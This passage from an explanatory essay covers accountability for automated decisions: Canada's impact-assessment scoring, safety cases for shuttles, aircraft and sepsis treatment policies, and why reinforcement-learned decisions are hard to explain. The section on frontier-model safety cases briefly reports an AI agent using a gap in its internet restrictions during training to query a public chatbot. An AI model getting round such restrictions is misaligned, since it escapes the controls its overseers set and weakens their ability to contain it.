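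Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consultation, audit trails and ways to appeal. If the department scores at least 80 per cent of these points (62 or more), it deducts 15 per cent from the risk score. It then divides the result by 169 to find the level.

Suppose a department plans a model that recommends whether to grant a disability benefit, and the model scores 90 for risk. If it scores 61 points for mitigation, the result is 90/169, or 53 per cent, which is Level III. One more point for mitigation lowers the result to 76.5/169, or 45 per cent, which is Level II. An officer has to make the final decision at Level III, but the software may make it at Level II, so one point on a questionnaire could determine whether anybody reads the claimant's file.

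| Level | Share of maximum score | Explanation | Peer review | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | General description, published | None | Software may decide |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | As Level I, plus individual reasons for a refusal or regulatory action | At least one expert | Software may decide |
| III, high | 51–75% | As Level II | At least one expert | A human makes the final decision |
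| IV, very high | 76–100% | As Level II | At least two experts and two independent reports | A human makes the final decision |

The peer-review requirements come from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The columns on explanation and human decisions follow the draft amendments in its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The draft kept the rule in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* that a human must make the final decision from Level III upwards. Both texts also require the department's most senior official to approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, to approve a Level IV system.

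From Level II upwards, the draft requires a department to tell a refused client "the reason or justification of the administrative decision". The department must describe the principal factors, for example through their weights or a decision tree, and say how officers used the output. Such an explanation would have helped the Houston teachers, who knew their scores but could not find out how SAS had reached them. Levels III and IV add protection through human decision-makers, reviewers and more senior approval, but the duty to explain does not become stricter.

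Peer reviewers check the questionnaire and confirm the level. They also look at data quality, fairness and whether the model suits its purpose. Under the guide, they should have access to the model "where possible", but they need not reproduce its results. The department chooses the reviewers, and may publish a plain-language summary instead of the full review if it justifies doing so.

The scoring method has two weaknesses. Impact and type of decision together carry only 60 points, or 36 per cent of the maximum, so a system with the most serious possible consequences for people would reach only Level II unless it also scored points for its data or design. Under the tool's instructions, departments also choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This makes sense for the mitigation questions, since a department should not get credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm.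 On the risk questions, however, a department can get a lower score because it knows little about its system.

### Evidence on compliance

Departments have to publish their assessments, so outsiders can see some of the results. Two assessments made with older versions of the tool show the effect of the deduction. An immigration system assessed by the Government of Canada (2023) had a risk score of 52 and a mitigation score of 35, and got no deduction. A system in another Government of Canada assessment had a risk score of 54 and a mitigation score of 37, and the deduction lowered its risk score to 46. The system with the higher initial risk score ended with the lower one, although both were at Level II.

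According to the immigration assessment, officials may withhold the system's rules from the public to protect the integrity of immigration. The Dutch government made much the same argument about SyRI. A Canadian department can apparently publish its assessment on time while applicants still cannot see the rules used to sort them.

A low rating can exempt a system from much of the Directive. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that helps manage employment insurance work shows a score of 30, which put the system at Level I. Under the rules at the time, the department did not have to get a peer review or notify claimants. The 2024 draft would require a notice at every level.

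It is harder to tell how many systems were never assessed. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, found that the employment and transport agencies, the veterans' department and the federal police had all used the assessment process. In the same year, Joanna Redden of Western University in Ontario published a register of 303 automated tools in Canada, nearly all of them federal. Departments had published only about 20 assessments by then. Many of the tools predate April 2020 or have no part in decisions about individuals, so the gap does not prove widespread breaches, but nobody outside government can easily tell which tools should have been assessed.

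Officials have also acknowledged challenges, including explanation, peer review and the timing of published assessments (Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*). The fourth review aimed to increase and verify compliance, which suggests that the government had not been checking it systematically (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*). The draft that followed would require a senior official to approve a summary of how a system meets the Directive and send it to the Secretariat before launch. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the amendments adopted in June 2025 strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials.

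The Directive is an internal government policy, not a statute, so a refused claimant may not be able to win in court merely by showing that a department skipped its peer review. She would have a better case if she could show that the decision was unreasonable or the procedure unfair. The published assessment might give her some evidence, since it records what the department knew about the system's risks before it used it to decide her claim.

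## What must be shown when a decision can injure someone?

A fatal collision can't be reversed, so the developer of a driverless shuttle has to justify its use before people depend on it. Safety regulators want evidence that a system is safe enough in stated conditions, such as a particular route, aircraft or group of patients. They rarely ask why it would make an individual decision, such as braking for a person or recommending a drug to a patient.

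### What an assurance case contains

Developers in safety-critical industries often set out this evidence in an assurance case, usually called a safety case when it concerns harm to people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Deciding what is acceptable requires a norm as well as measurements. Tests can measure how often a shuttle fails to detect a pedestrian, but somebody has to decide what failure rate is tolerable.

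Suppose a town wants to run a shuttle along a road with one pedestrian crossing. In miniature, the developer's case might look like this:

| Part | In the shuttle's case |
|---|---|
| Claim | In daylight and dry weather, at up to 25 km/h, the shuttle stops for anyone on the crossing |
| Argument | It can stop within 20 metres, so detecting people at 50 metres leaves enough room |
| Evidence | Brake tests, and 3,000 test approaches in which the detector missed nobody |
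| Assumptions | The camera is clean, and the people in the tests resemble those who use the crossing |
| Known counter-evidence | An earlier version of the detector missed two people in wheelchairs |

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a detector that misses nobody in n independent trials could still have a true miss rate as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. For 3,000 approaches, that is one miss in 1,000. If the shuttle meets someone on the crossing 200 times a day, it could therefore miss someone about once every five days. The detector gets further chances as the shuttle comes closer, but the developer would need separate evidence about those, since whatever hid the person in one image may also hide her in the next.

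A reader can use the last row to question the evidence further. If only 12 of the 3,000 approaches involved wheelchairs, the results would still be consistent with a miss rate above one in five for wheelchair users.

### Standards for vehicles and aircraft

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, guides developers through building such a case for a machine-learning component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. The early stages turn hazards into measurable requirements. In one example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify and correctly locate pedestrians on or near the crossing. This becomes a requirement that the box the network draws around a pedestrian be at most 10 per cent larger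 in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the pedestrian.

A general accuracy score would not be enough because it counts every misreading as one error, and reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than reading it as 30. Developers must also write down their assumptions, including the large one that the safety requirements given to the component are correct. AMLAS leaves that to the safety case for the whole vehicle. The full process is laborious. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to an emergency-braking system for pedestrians and reports 34 pieces of safety evidence.

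AMLAS calls interpretability a "soft constraint". It may be crucial to whether people accept a component, but developers can include it among the safety requirements only if they link it clearly to a safety outcome. In cancer screening, for example, seeing which part of an X-ray the network relied on might help a radiologist catch the network's errors. The developer would need evidence that radiologists do catch more errors this way.

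Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised learning, where a developer can settle the data before training. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it, using a delivery vehicle as its example, and finds that the data and learning stages may overlap. In reinforcement learning, the reward influences which situations the system explores, and so which data it gathers. A delivery vehicle rewarded mainly for speed might learn to avoid crowded streets, leaving its developer with few records of how it behaves among pedestrians.

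UL 4600, an American standard published in April 2020, covers the whole automated vehicle. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that it concerns the quality of the safety argument, or safety case, and prescribes no particular technology or test. The standard lists topics that the safety case must address, but meeting its requirements may not be enough to make the case acceptable, according to the scope text in GlobalSpec's *UL Standards & Engagement Evaluation of Autonomous Products UL 4600*. Under UL 4600, a company would use an explanation method where it supports a claim, such as that the detector responds to people and not to the painted stripes. An engineer or assessor would read the explanation, rather than the pedestrian.

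The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives explanation a larger role, naming "AI explainability" and "learning assurance" among its foundation concepts. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which AIN (2024) reported in March, covers systems that enhance human capabilities and systems that work in a team with people. Engineers normally assure aircraft software by tracing code back to requirements, but nobody can trace a network's weights this way. Learning assurance instead covers how the developer produced the weights, including whether the data cover the intended flight conditions and whether the model performs well on new data.

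EASA distinguishes explanations by who uses them. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need to examine how a model behaves and why it failed, while pilots need something they can absorb in the time they have to act. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes an aircraft-detection network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter because its training images included a helicopter whose rotor pylon has a similar triangular shape. Engineers who know this can change the training data, but a pilot would mainly need to know when to distrust the display.

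### Learned treatment policies

In medicine, a learned system may recommend a series of doses. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It recommended doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The researchers sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and doses into 25 combinations, and rewarded the system when patients survived. They developed it on about 17,000 intensive-care admissions at one American hospital and tested it on about 79,000 at 128 others. Death rates were lowest where doctors' doses matched its recommendations.

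The AI Clinician had treated nobody. Its developers relied on off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would perform from records of decisions made under an old one. A common method, importance weighting, gives each past patient a weight:

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / b(a₂|s₂)] × …

Here s₁ is the patient's condition at the first decision and a₁ is the treatment she received. π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy would choose that treatment in that condition, and b(a|s) is the probability that the doctors would. The estimated value of the new policy is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes, G:

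V = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose the new policy would start a drug now for every patient in this condition, while doctors start it for one in five. A patient who received it gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, because she represents herself and four similar patients who did not. Those four get a weight of 0.

Over a series of decisions, the number of records that match the policy at every step can fall sharply. If doctors agree with the policy 70 per cent of the time, independently at each step, 700 of 1,000 records still match after one decision and about 28 after ten. After 18 decisions, or 72 hours in the AI Clinician's four-hour steps, fewer than two still match.

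The remaining records may also have very unequal weights. With three patients weighted 1, 1 and 8, the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw² = 100/66, or about 1.5. Estimated survival is 80 per cent if only the patient weighted 8 lived, and 20 per cent if only she died.

The weights also cannot correct for factors that nobody recorded. If doctors gave higher doses to patients who looked worse in ways the database did not capture, the doses would seem to cause deaths. Omer Gottesman and colleagues raised these problems in their 2019 guidelines for reinforcement learning in health care, and also asked whether a learned policy would behave sensibly with future patients. That year, Russell Jeter and colleagues examined the AI Clinician's suggestions for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned optimal treatment.

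Komorowski's group later worked with safety engineers from York to test the AI Clinician's safety. In 2022, Paul Festor and colleagues defined four hazards in treating sepsis and counted how often doctors and the system chose hazardous doses. The system chose them less often than doctors did for three of the hazards, and there was no significant difference for the fourth. The researchers then changed the reward to discourage such choices and retrained the system. These results support the claim that the system avoids known dangers, which is easier to establish from old records than the claim that it saves lives.

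### From old records to trials

The OVISS study, published in *JAMA* in 2025, examined the narrower question of when doctors should add a second drug, vasopressin, for patients in septic shock who are already receiving norepinephrine. Alexandre Kalimouttou and colleagues trained a policy on hourly records of 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 American hospitals. The policy would have given vasopressin to 87 per cent of the test patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31 per cent. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* notes that the policy would also have started vasopressin earlier, at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 in practice.

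Patients whose treatment resembled the policy's had 19 per cent lower odds of dying in hospital. *ABC'S of AI*, a framework to help clinicians interpret such studies, urges caution because randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs had led doctors to expect a smaller benefit. The relative risk of death in those trials was 0.95 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04), which does not establish a benefit.

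Odds ratios make the difference look slightly larger than relative risks do. If 30 per cent of patients would otherwise die, 19 per cent lower odds means that about 26 per cent die, a relative risk of 0.86, which is still just outside the trials' interval. The policy's timing of treatment may offer a real advantage. Those trials mostly did not test timing, and some subgroup analyses of earlier trials support such an advantage. Alternatively, the doctors may have departed from the policy more often with patients who were already harder to save.

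Random assignment can separate these possibilities. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes VASSPR, a trial in which hospitals switch between starting vasopressin when other vasopressors reach a total dose equivalent to 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute and starting it at 0.4. Doctors may still depart from the threshold for an individual patient. If the lower threshold saves lives, the result will support giving vasopressin early, but it will not show that a learned policy chooses better than a fixed threshold that any doctor can remember. London's defence of opaque treatments relied on trials of the treatments themselves, and a learned policy would need such a trial too.

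### What clinicians must be told

In the United States, an explanation can affect whether software must meet medical-device rules. A 2016 statute removed some decision-support software from the definition of a device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets that statute in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One condition for this exclusion, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), is that the software must be intended to let a professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends telling her the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and, in plain language, how the developer built and validated the algorithm.

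Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* points out that the 2026 guidance is more permissive about software that gives a single recommendation. But The National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether independent review is possible. A policy that advised a doctor on vasopressin every hour during septic shock would probably fail this test, so its developer would have to satisfy the device rules with evidence that it is safe and effective.

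A doctor would find such a policy hard to review because its advice is based on a prediction of reward over many hours, which she cannot check against the patient's chart. An explanation may not change what she does. In 2023, Myura Nagendran and colleagues gave sepsis cases to 86 intensive-care doctors. An AI system's recommendation strongly influenced their prescriptions, but adding a simple explanation had no further effect, and how useful the doctors found the explanation did not predict whether it had influenced them.

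The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent exemption for software whose reasoning clinicians can review. Software that informs treatment decisions falls into at least class IIa, a medium-risk class, and into the highest class if a decision based on it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent "notified body" must assess such software before sale. The manufacturer must supply instructions covering the software's performance and remaining risks, but the regulation does not expressly require a reason for each recommendation. From August 2028, the AI Act's rules on interpretable output and human oversight should help clinicians who use high-risk devices, but the patient's right to an explanation under Article 86 does not apply to a system just because it is a medical device.

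### Safety cases before training

AI companies have begun to apply the idea to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which can cause harm even during training. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent used a gap in its internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. On 29 September OpenAI proposed that companies submit a structured safety case before training frontier models by reinforcement learning. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the case, and each could veto the training run. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time.

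The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement-learning training, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company. OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify its practices. Until it finishes, outsiders can't tell what a complete safety case must contain or how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic was more specific in its 2024 sketches of safety cases, writing that a full case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe.

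According to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI resumed this training on 1 October with tighter security and no internet access. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed limit on capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. The proposal measures capability mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published. A company might therefore decide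 for itself when it must make a safety case.

### Cases written to fit the conclusion

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved. Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, argued in 2011 that someone asked to show that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't.

The standard example of a careless safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about thirty years. When the manufacturer handed over its work, more than 40 per cent of the hazards were still "open" and another 30 per cent were unclassified. He concluded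 that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

Leveson's remedy was to have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe. John Goodenough and colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute developed a related method, in which the author lists reasons to doubt each claim and then tries to eliminate them. The shuttle's developer would have to list wheelchairs as a doubt and could remove it only with enough tests. This makes omissions easier to spot, but an author under pressure can still list only the doubts she knows how to answer. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, has a similar worry about OpenAI's listing of risks. He would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard prevents it, which would record more counter-evidence.

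Independent review is a stronger remedy if the reviewers check the evidence. An independent adviser endorsed the Nimrod safety case without properly checking the manufacturer's reports. The managers who can veto OpenAI's training runs all work for OpenAI. Three weeks after the company resumed training, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal system. OpenAI has since engaged four outside assessors, but thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers this arrangement weaker than the employee-level access its chief executive had pledged.

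A developer can also commit in advance to what result would disprove its claim. The shuttle's operator might agree to suspend the service if the detector misses more than one person in 1,000 approaches. This works for frequent, observable failures but is too slow for rare ones. To support a claim of at most one death in 10 million crossings, the operator would need about 30 million crossings without a death. In the meantime, it would have to monitor near misses and conditions that break its assumptions, such as dirty cameras.

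These remedies all take time, and commercial pressure can leave too little of it. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in October 2026 that sprinting from one launch to the next left the company too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He blamed the culture rather than a missing rule, as Haddon-Cave largely had. Even so, a written case gives a sceptic something specific to check. The Nimrod's unresolved hazards were recorded in the manufacturer's own documents, and a reviewer who read those documents could have found the hazards before the aircraft flew.

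## Why are decisions learned by reinforcement harder to explain?

A model that predicts default treats each borrower separately, so an explanation only has to connect her data with her score. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) points out that reinforcement learning links decisions over time, because the system's earlier actions partly determine the situations it faces later. A customer who owes €1,200 on a €4,000 limit is using 30 per cent of her credit. If the system cuts the limit to €1,500, the same debt becomes 80 per cent, which may count against her in next month's review. "High use of available credit" would then be an accurate reason for a further cut, but it would leave out the fact that the bank's earlier cut had raised the percentage.

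Dazeley and colleagues add that such a system pursues a goal, which the people it affects will not necessarily know.

### Reasons that lie in the future

Suppose that keeping a customer's limit would earn the bank €10 now and nothing later, while cutting it would earn nothing now and €20 at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the limit is worth €10 and cutting it is worth 0.9 × 20 = €18, so the system cuts it. The whole €18 comes from a forecast of the later gain. If that gain were really €11, cutting would be worth only €9.90 and the system should have kept the limit.

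A letter listing the facts in her file would give her the evidence for the forecast but not the forecast. To contest the cut, she would need to know what the bank expected to happen and how often such forecasts are right. She cannot prove the forecast wrong by waiting, because nobody will see how she would have managed a €4,000 limit.

A forecast can also fit past records well and still be a bad guide to action. *Beyond Ads* (Henderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a survey of how governments might use systems that learn from their own decisions, describes a model that associated asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthmatic patients did die less often, but only because doctors treated them quickly and thoroughly. A hospital that gave them lower priority would remove the treatment that lowered their risk. US courts can overturn agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious",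 and on one interpretation this standard bars agencies from relying on spurious correlations, however well they predict. An agency would then have to show that its action produces the expected benefit.

Ride-hailing companies act on forecasts every few seconds. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes the system that the American company Lyft rolled out in 2021. It gathers the waiting riders and free drivers, gives every possible pair a weight, and chooses the set of matches with the highest total weight. Reinforcement learning improves the weights by estimating drivers' future earnings, which depend on where each trip would leave them.

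The best set of matches can look wrong to an individual driver. In the paper's example, driver B is two minutes from a rider and driver A is three minutes away. A second rider then appears, five minutes from B and ten from A. Sending B to the first rider and A to the second would take 12 minutes of driving in total, but swapping them takes only 8. If B asks why he did not get the nearer ride, the explanation depends on where other people were and, with Lyft's newer weights, on expected demand across the city. The Amsterdam judges required Uber to give drivers the main factors behind ride allocation and their relative weight. B could receive such a list and still be unable to check the decision without knowing who else was waiting.

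Lyft tested the system for weeks by switching whole markets back and forth between the old and new methods. It estimated that each year the new method let drivers serve millions more riders and brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue. Nearly everyone who wrote the paper has worked for Lyft. The results are good evidence that the new method works on average, but they do not show whether it treated any particular driver fairly.

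### Decisions made in order to learn

A system that learns by trial and error must sometimes take an action that does not currently look best, which is called exploration. The simplest method is to choose at random in a fixed share of cases. With two actions and a 5 per cent exploration rate, half the random choices fall on the action the system rates higher, so 2.5 per cent of all decisions use the lower-rated action. A bank that reviewed 100,000 accounts a month would apply the lower-rated action to 2,500 of them.

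If a bank's system tries a random action and cuts a customer's credit limit, the true reason for the cut is the random draw. Software that explains action values could still list plausible factors, such as her late salary, but that list would be false. Read literally, the American rule that reasons must describe the factors actually considered would require the bank to tell her that it cut her limit at random, to see what would happen.

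Exploration does not have to be random, however. In the summer of 2020 Greece used a system called Eva to decide which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, report that it ran at all 40 points of entry from 6 August to 1 November. In the peak months of August and September it processed forms from about 42,000 households a day, and Greece tested roughly one in six of those that arrived. Eva worked in a loop:

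1. It grouped travellers into types, in practice by country and sometimes by region.
2. It estimated how common infection was in each type from recent test results.
3. It gave each type a score that combined this estimate with the value of learning more about the type.
4. It allocated tests by score, within the limits of each airport, seaport or land crossing.
5. It used the results, which took one or two days, to update the estimates.

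Most tests went to the types of traveller with the most infection, but a few went to types about which Eva had little recent data. Without those few tests, a sudden rise in infections among these types could have gone unnoticed. A traveller tested for this purpose could have received a proper reason, namely that Greece had tested too few people from her region to know the risk. The score would not explain why officials tested her rather than someone else of the same type.

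At the peak, Eva found an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. It also found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies based on each country's published cases, deaths or share of positive tests would have. The advantage over random testing fell to 1.36 times in October, when fewer people arrived and Greece could test a larger share of them. These comparisons come from reweighting Eva's records, not from a trial. A press notice on the science news site Scimex, *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021), gives the same main figures for the version published in *Nature*.

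Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues report in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* that some of the people working with Eva's designers at first thought the exploratory tests were wasteful. The designers answered with charts showing how uncertain each estimate was. A standard algorithm would really have wasted tests, because it would have kept testing a type of traveller whose infection rate was uncertain until the laboratory results came back. On data for 1 September, it would have tested more than half the arrivals from a country with 0.54 infections per thousand travellers, but only about 30 per cent of those from a country with 2.89. Tested travellers had to isolate for a day or two while they waited for results, so those from the safer country would have had good grounds to object. Eva avoided this excess testing by treating pending tests as information already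 on its way.

### Do lotteries and trials offer a standard?

Governments already make some decisions at random and defend doing so. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) randomly selects about 15,000 tax returns a year for research audits, which examine each return almost line by line. The IRS uses these audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, whereas it selects returns for other audits because it expects to find something wrong. Federal law requires agencies to produce statistically valid estimates of improper payments, so the random audits serve a recognised public purpose. Critics object that the audits burden people who have done nothing wrong.

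Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, asked whether one method could both recover tax and produce the estimate. The team, which included IRS staff, replayed research audits from 2006 to 2014 and let each method choose 600 returns a year:

| Method | Unpaid tax found | Bias in the estimate of average underpayment | Audits that found less than $200 |
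|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 36.5% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 37.6% |
| Choose entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 53.1% |

Adaptive bin sampling sorts tax returns into groups by predicted underpayment, favours the riskier groups, and draws returns at random within each. Because every return has a known chance of selection, analysts can correct for the uneven sampling by counting a return with a 1-in-50 chance as 50 returns. However, the method's estimates varied about twice as much from run to run as those from a fully random sample.

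A taxpayer selected in this way could be told which facts about her return gave it, say, a 1-in-50 chance of being audited, and that the IRS then picked it in a random draw. She could challenge the facts, and an auditor could check that the draw was fair. The IRS does not select audits like this. The researchers say the agency is drawing on their work and related research but will not use any model from the paper directly.

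Choosing cases because their outcomes are uncertain can be harder to defend than choosing them at random. Another method in the study favoured returns whose outcome was hard to predict. It audited more people with incomes above $1 million than the method in the table's first row, but did not recover more tax, because its predictions were least reliable for that group. Those taxpayers would have faced extra audits largely because the model had too little information about them.

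Brazil began auditing local governments at random in 2003. A later study cited in *Beyond Ads* found that a learned model would have caught nearly twice as much corruption. But random selection makes it hard for a mayor whose town is audited to claim that the government targeted a political opponent, an advantage this comparison leaves out.

Clinical trials normally require the patient's consent and genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. *Beyond Ads* compares learning systems with adaptive trials, which limit how many patients receive a treatment that is proving ineffective. It does not address when an agency may decide at random, but these practices suggest some conditions. The agency should have the authority to do so, announce it in advance, need the information, and know each person's chance of being selected. The people selected should face only a modest burden or have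 agreed to a larger one.

Research audits meet most of these conditions. About one in 13,000 people is selected each year, from some 200 million returns, and an audit that finds nothing takes up her time but none of her money. The bank's random cuts meet the conditions much less well. When the system would otherwise keep customers' limits, the cuts affect one customer in 40 at every review. Nobody has agreed to them, and they continue at the same rate even where the bank already knows what a cut would do. The bank could instead explore only actions that are unlikely to hurt anyone, such as small increases for customers who have asked for more credit. A welfare office has even less freedom to experiment, because it cannot withhold a benefit from someone legally entitled to it just to learn what happens.

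### Explanations nobody would defend

Designers have to express what they want as a number, and the number usually leaves something out. In the audit study, the reward was the extra tax that an audit found, which the study acknowledges ignores deterrence. A policy trained on this reward might never audit cafés that each hide a few hundred dollars, even if auditing a handful of them would make thousands of others pay. Telling a taxpayer "We expected to collect more from you than from them" would truthfully explain the choice, but it would not show that the IRS was enforcing the law sensibly.

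Lyft's reward is the driver's earnings in dollars, so a trip to a quiet suburb can be worth less than an equal-fare trip to the city centre, where the driver will soon find another passenger. When drivers are scarce, someone travelling home to the suburb might wait longer because her destination is bad for future business. Lyft would probably not want to give her that explanation, especially if most people in the suburb were poor.

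Worse, the card-limit system might learn to raise the limits of customers who often pay late but never default. If its reward is revenue minus losses, their late fees increase the reward. A faithful explanation would then be "we expect you to keep paying late fees". Perhaps nobody at the bank intended this, but the reward encouraged it. *Beyond Ads* cites research which found that recommendation systems can similarly learn to change what users like, because that makes their goal easier to reach.

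A deployer in this position will be tempted to give a more respectable reason, such as the customer's long history with the bank, but the Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires an account of the procedure "actually applied". The embarrassing explanation is also the most useful one for a regulator, because it points to a fault in the reward that affects every account. Glanois and colleagues argue that people need to be able to understand the inputs, the reward and the policy. An explanation that covers only the inputs and the policy could show that frequent late payment led to a higher limit, but not why the system had learned to do this.

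### When the policy has changed since

Some systems keep learning after deployment. Lyft's dispatcher updates itself in real time, and its designers admit that such an algorithm is difficult to trust. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) describes another ride-hailing dispatcher that learns mainly from live trips, without training on past records. It also adjusts the weights of the components in its matching score as it runs, so if a platform told drivers the relative importance of each factor, that explanation could be wrong within a day.

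The card example shows how quickly a decision can lose its basis. When the system cut the customer's limit, it valued cutting at €18 and keeping at €10. Suppose it then cuts the limits of five similar customers in turn, and each cut brings in €5 (€4.50 after discounting) at the next step instead of €20. If the system moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards each new result, the value of cutting falls to €15.30, €13.14, €11.41, €10.03 and finally €8.92. This is below the €10 value of keeping, so the system would now keep her limit.

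If she complains at that point and the reviewer runs her file through the current system, it will recommend keeping the limit and give reasons for that recommendation, not for the cut. To explain the cut, he needs the policy as it stood at the time, which the bank may not have saved. The new result is still useful to her because it suggests that the forecast behind the cut was too optimistic, which is a good argument for restoring her limit now.

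Eva raised the same problem in a milder form. It stopped using test results after about 16 days and could redefine its traveller types every week, for instance by splitting "Spain" into Madrid and the rest of the country. If a traveller from Madrid asked in October why Greece had tested her in August, the type Eva had assigned her to in August might no longer have existed.

Developers can avoid much of this by keeping the policy fixed between updates. According to Azagirre and colleagues, earlier dispatch systems typically learned from historical data, ran unchanged for a long time, and then learned again from the records they had collected. Lyft wanted faster adaptation because the pandemic had upset supply and demand in ways that differed from place to place. Greece had a similar reason to adapt quickly, since infections could rise within days. A bank that reviews accounts once a month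 has a weaker case for letting its policy change between reviews. If it releases fixed versions instead, it can at least say which version cut the customer's limit.

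## What can be read from a policy built in parts?

An action value combines everything a system expects from an action into one number. The bank's system valued cutting a customer's limit at €18 and keeping it at €10, but neither total shows whether the bank hoped to avoid losses or to collect late fees. Designers can make such reasons easier to see by building the system in parts. They can give the reward named components, divide the policy into named sub-tasks, or assemble the network from smaller ones. An inspector can then see what each part contributed, although a part's name may not describe what it does.

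### Splitting the reward

Many rewards are already sums. A bank that rewards its system for revenue minus losses could record interest, fees and defaults separately, and the action value then splits in the same way:

Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

Q_c(s,a) is the total future reward of type c expected after taking action a in situation s. The system still picks the action with the highest sum of Q_c(s,a) across all reward types.

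Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, use these components to explain why a system prefers one action to another. Their "reward difference explanation" subtracts the components of the rejected action from those of the chosen one. With invented figures in euros, the card customer's case might look like this:

| Component | Cut the limit | Keep the limit | Difference |
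|---|---|---|---|
| Losses from default | −2 | −8 | +6 |
| Cost of money set aside against losses | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| Interest and fees | 9 | 13 | −4 |
| Risk that she closes the account | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 4 | 0 | +4 |

A system with 20 components would produce a list too long for most readers, so the same researchers define a "minimal sufficient explanation", the smallest set of favourable differences that together outweigh all the unfavourable ones. The unfavourable differences here total 5, and the difference of 6 for default losses exceeds that by itself. The bank could therefore say that it cut the limit because it expected smaller losses from default.

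The method also reports which drawbacks make each of those reasons necessary. Without the 6, the short explanation would contain no reason for cutting, so any drawback would outweigh it. The method reports the largest drawback, the €4 of lost interest and fees.

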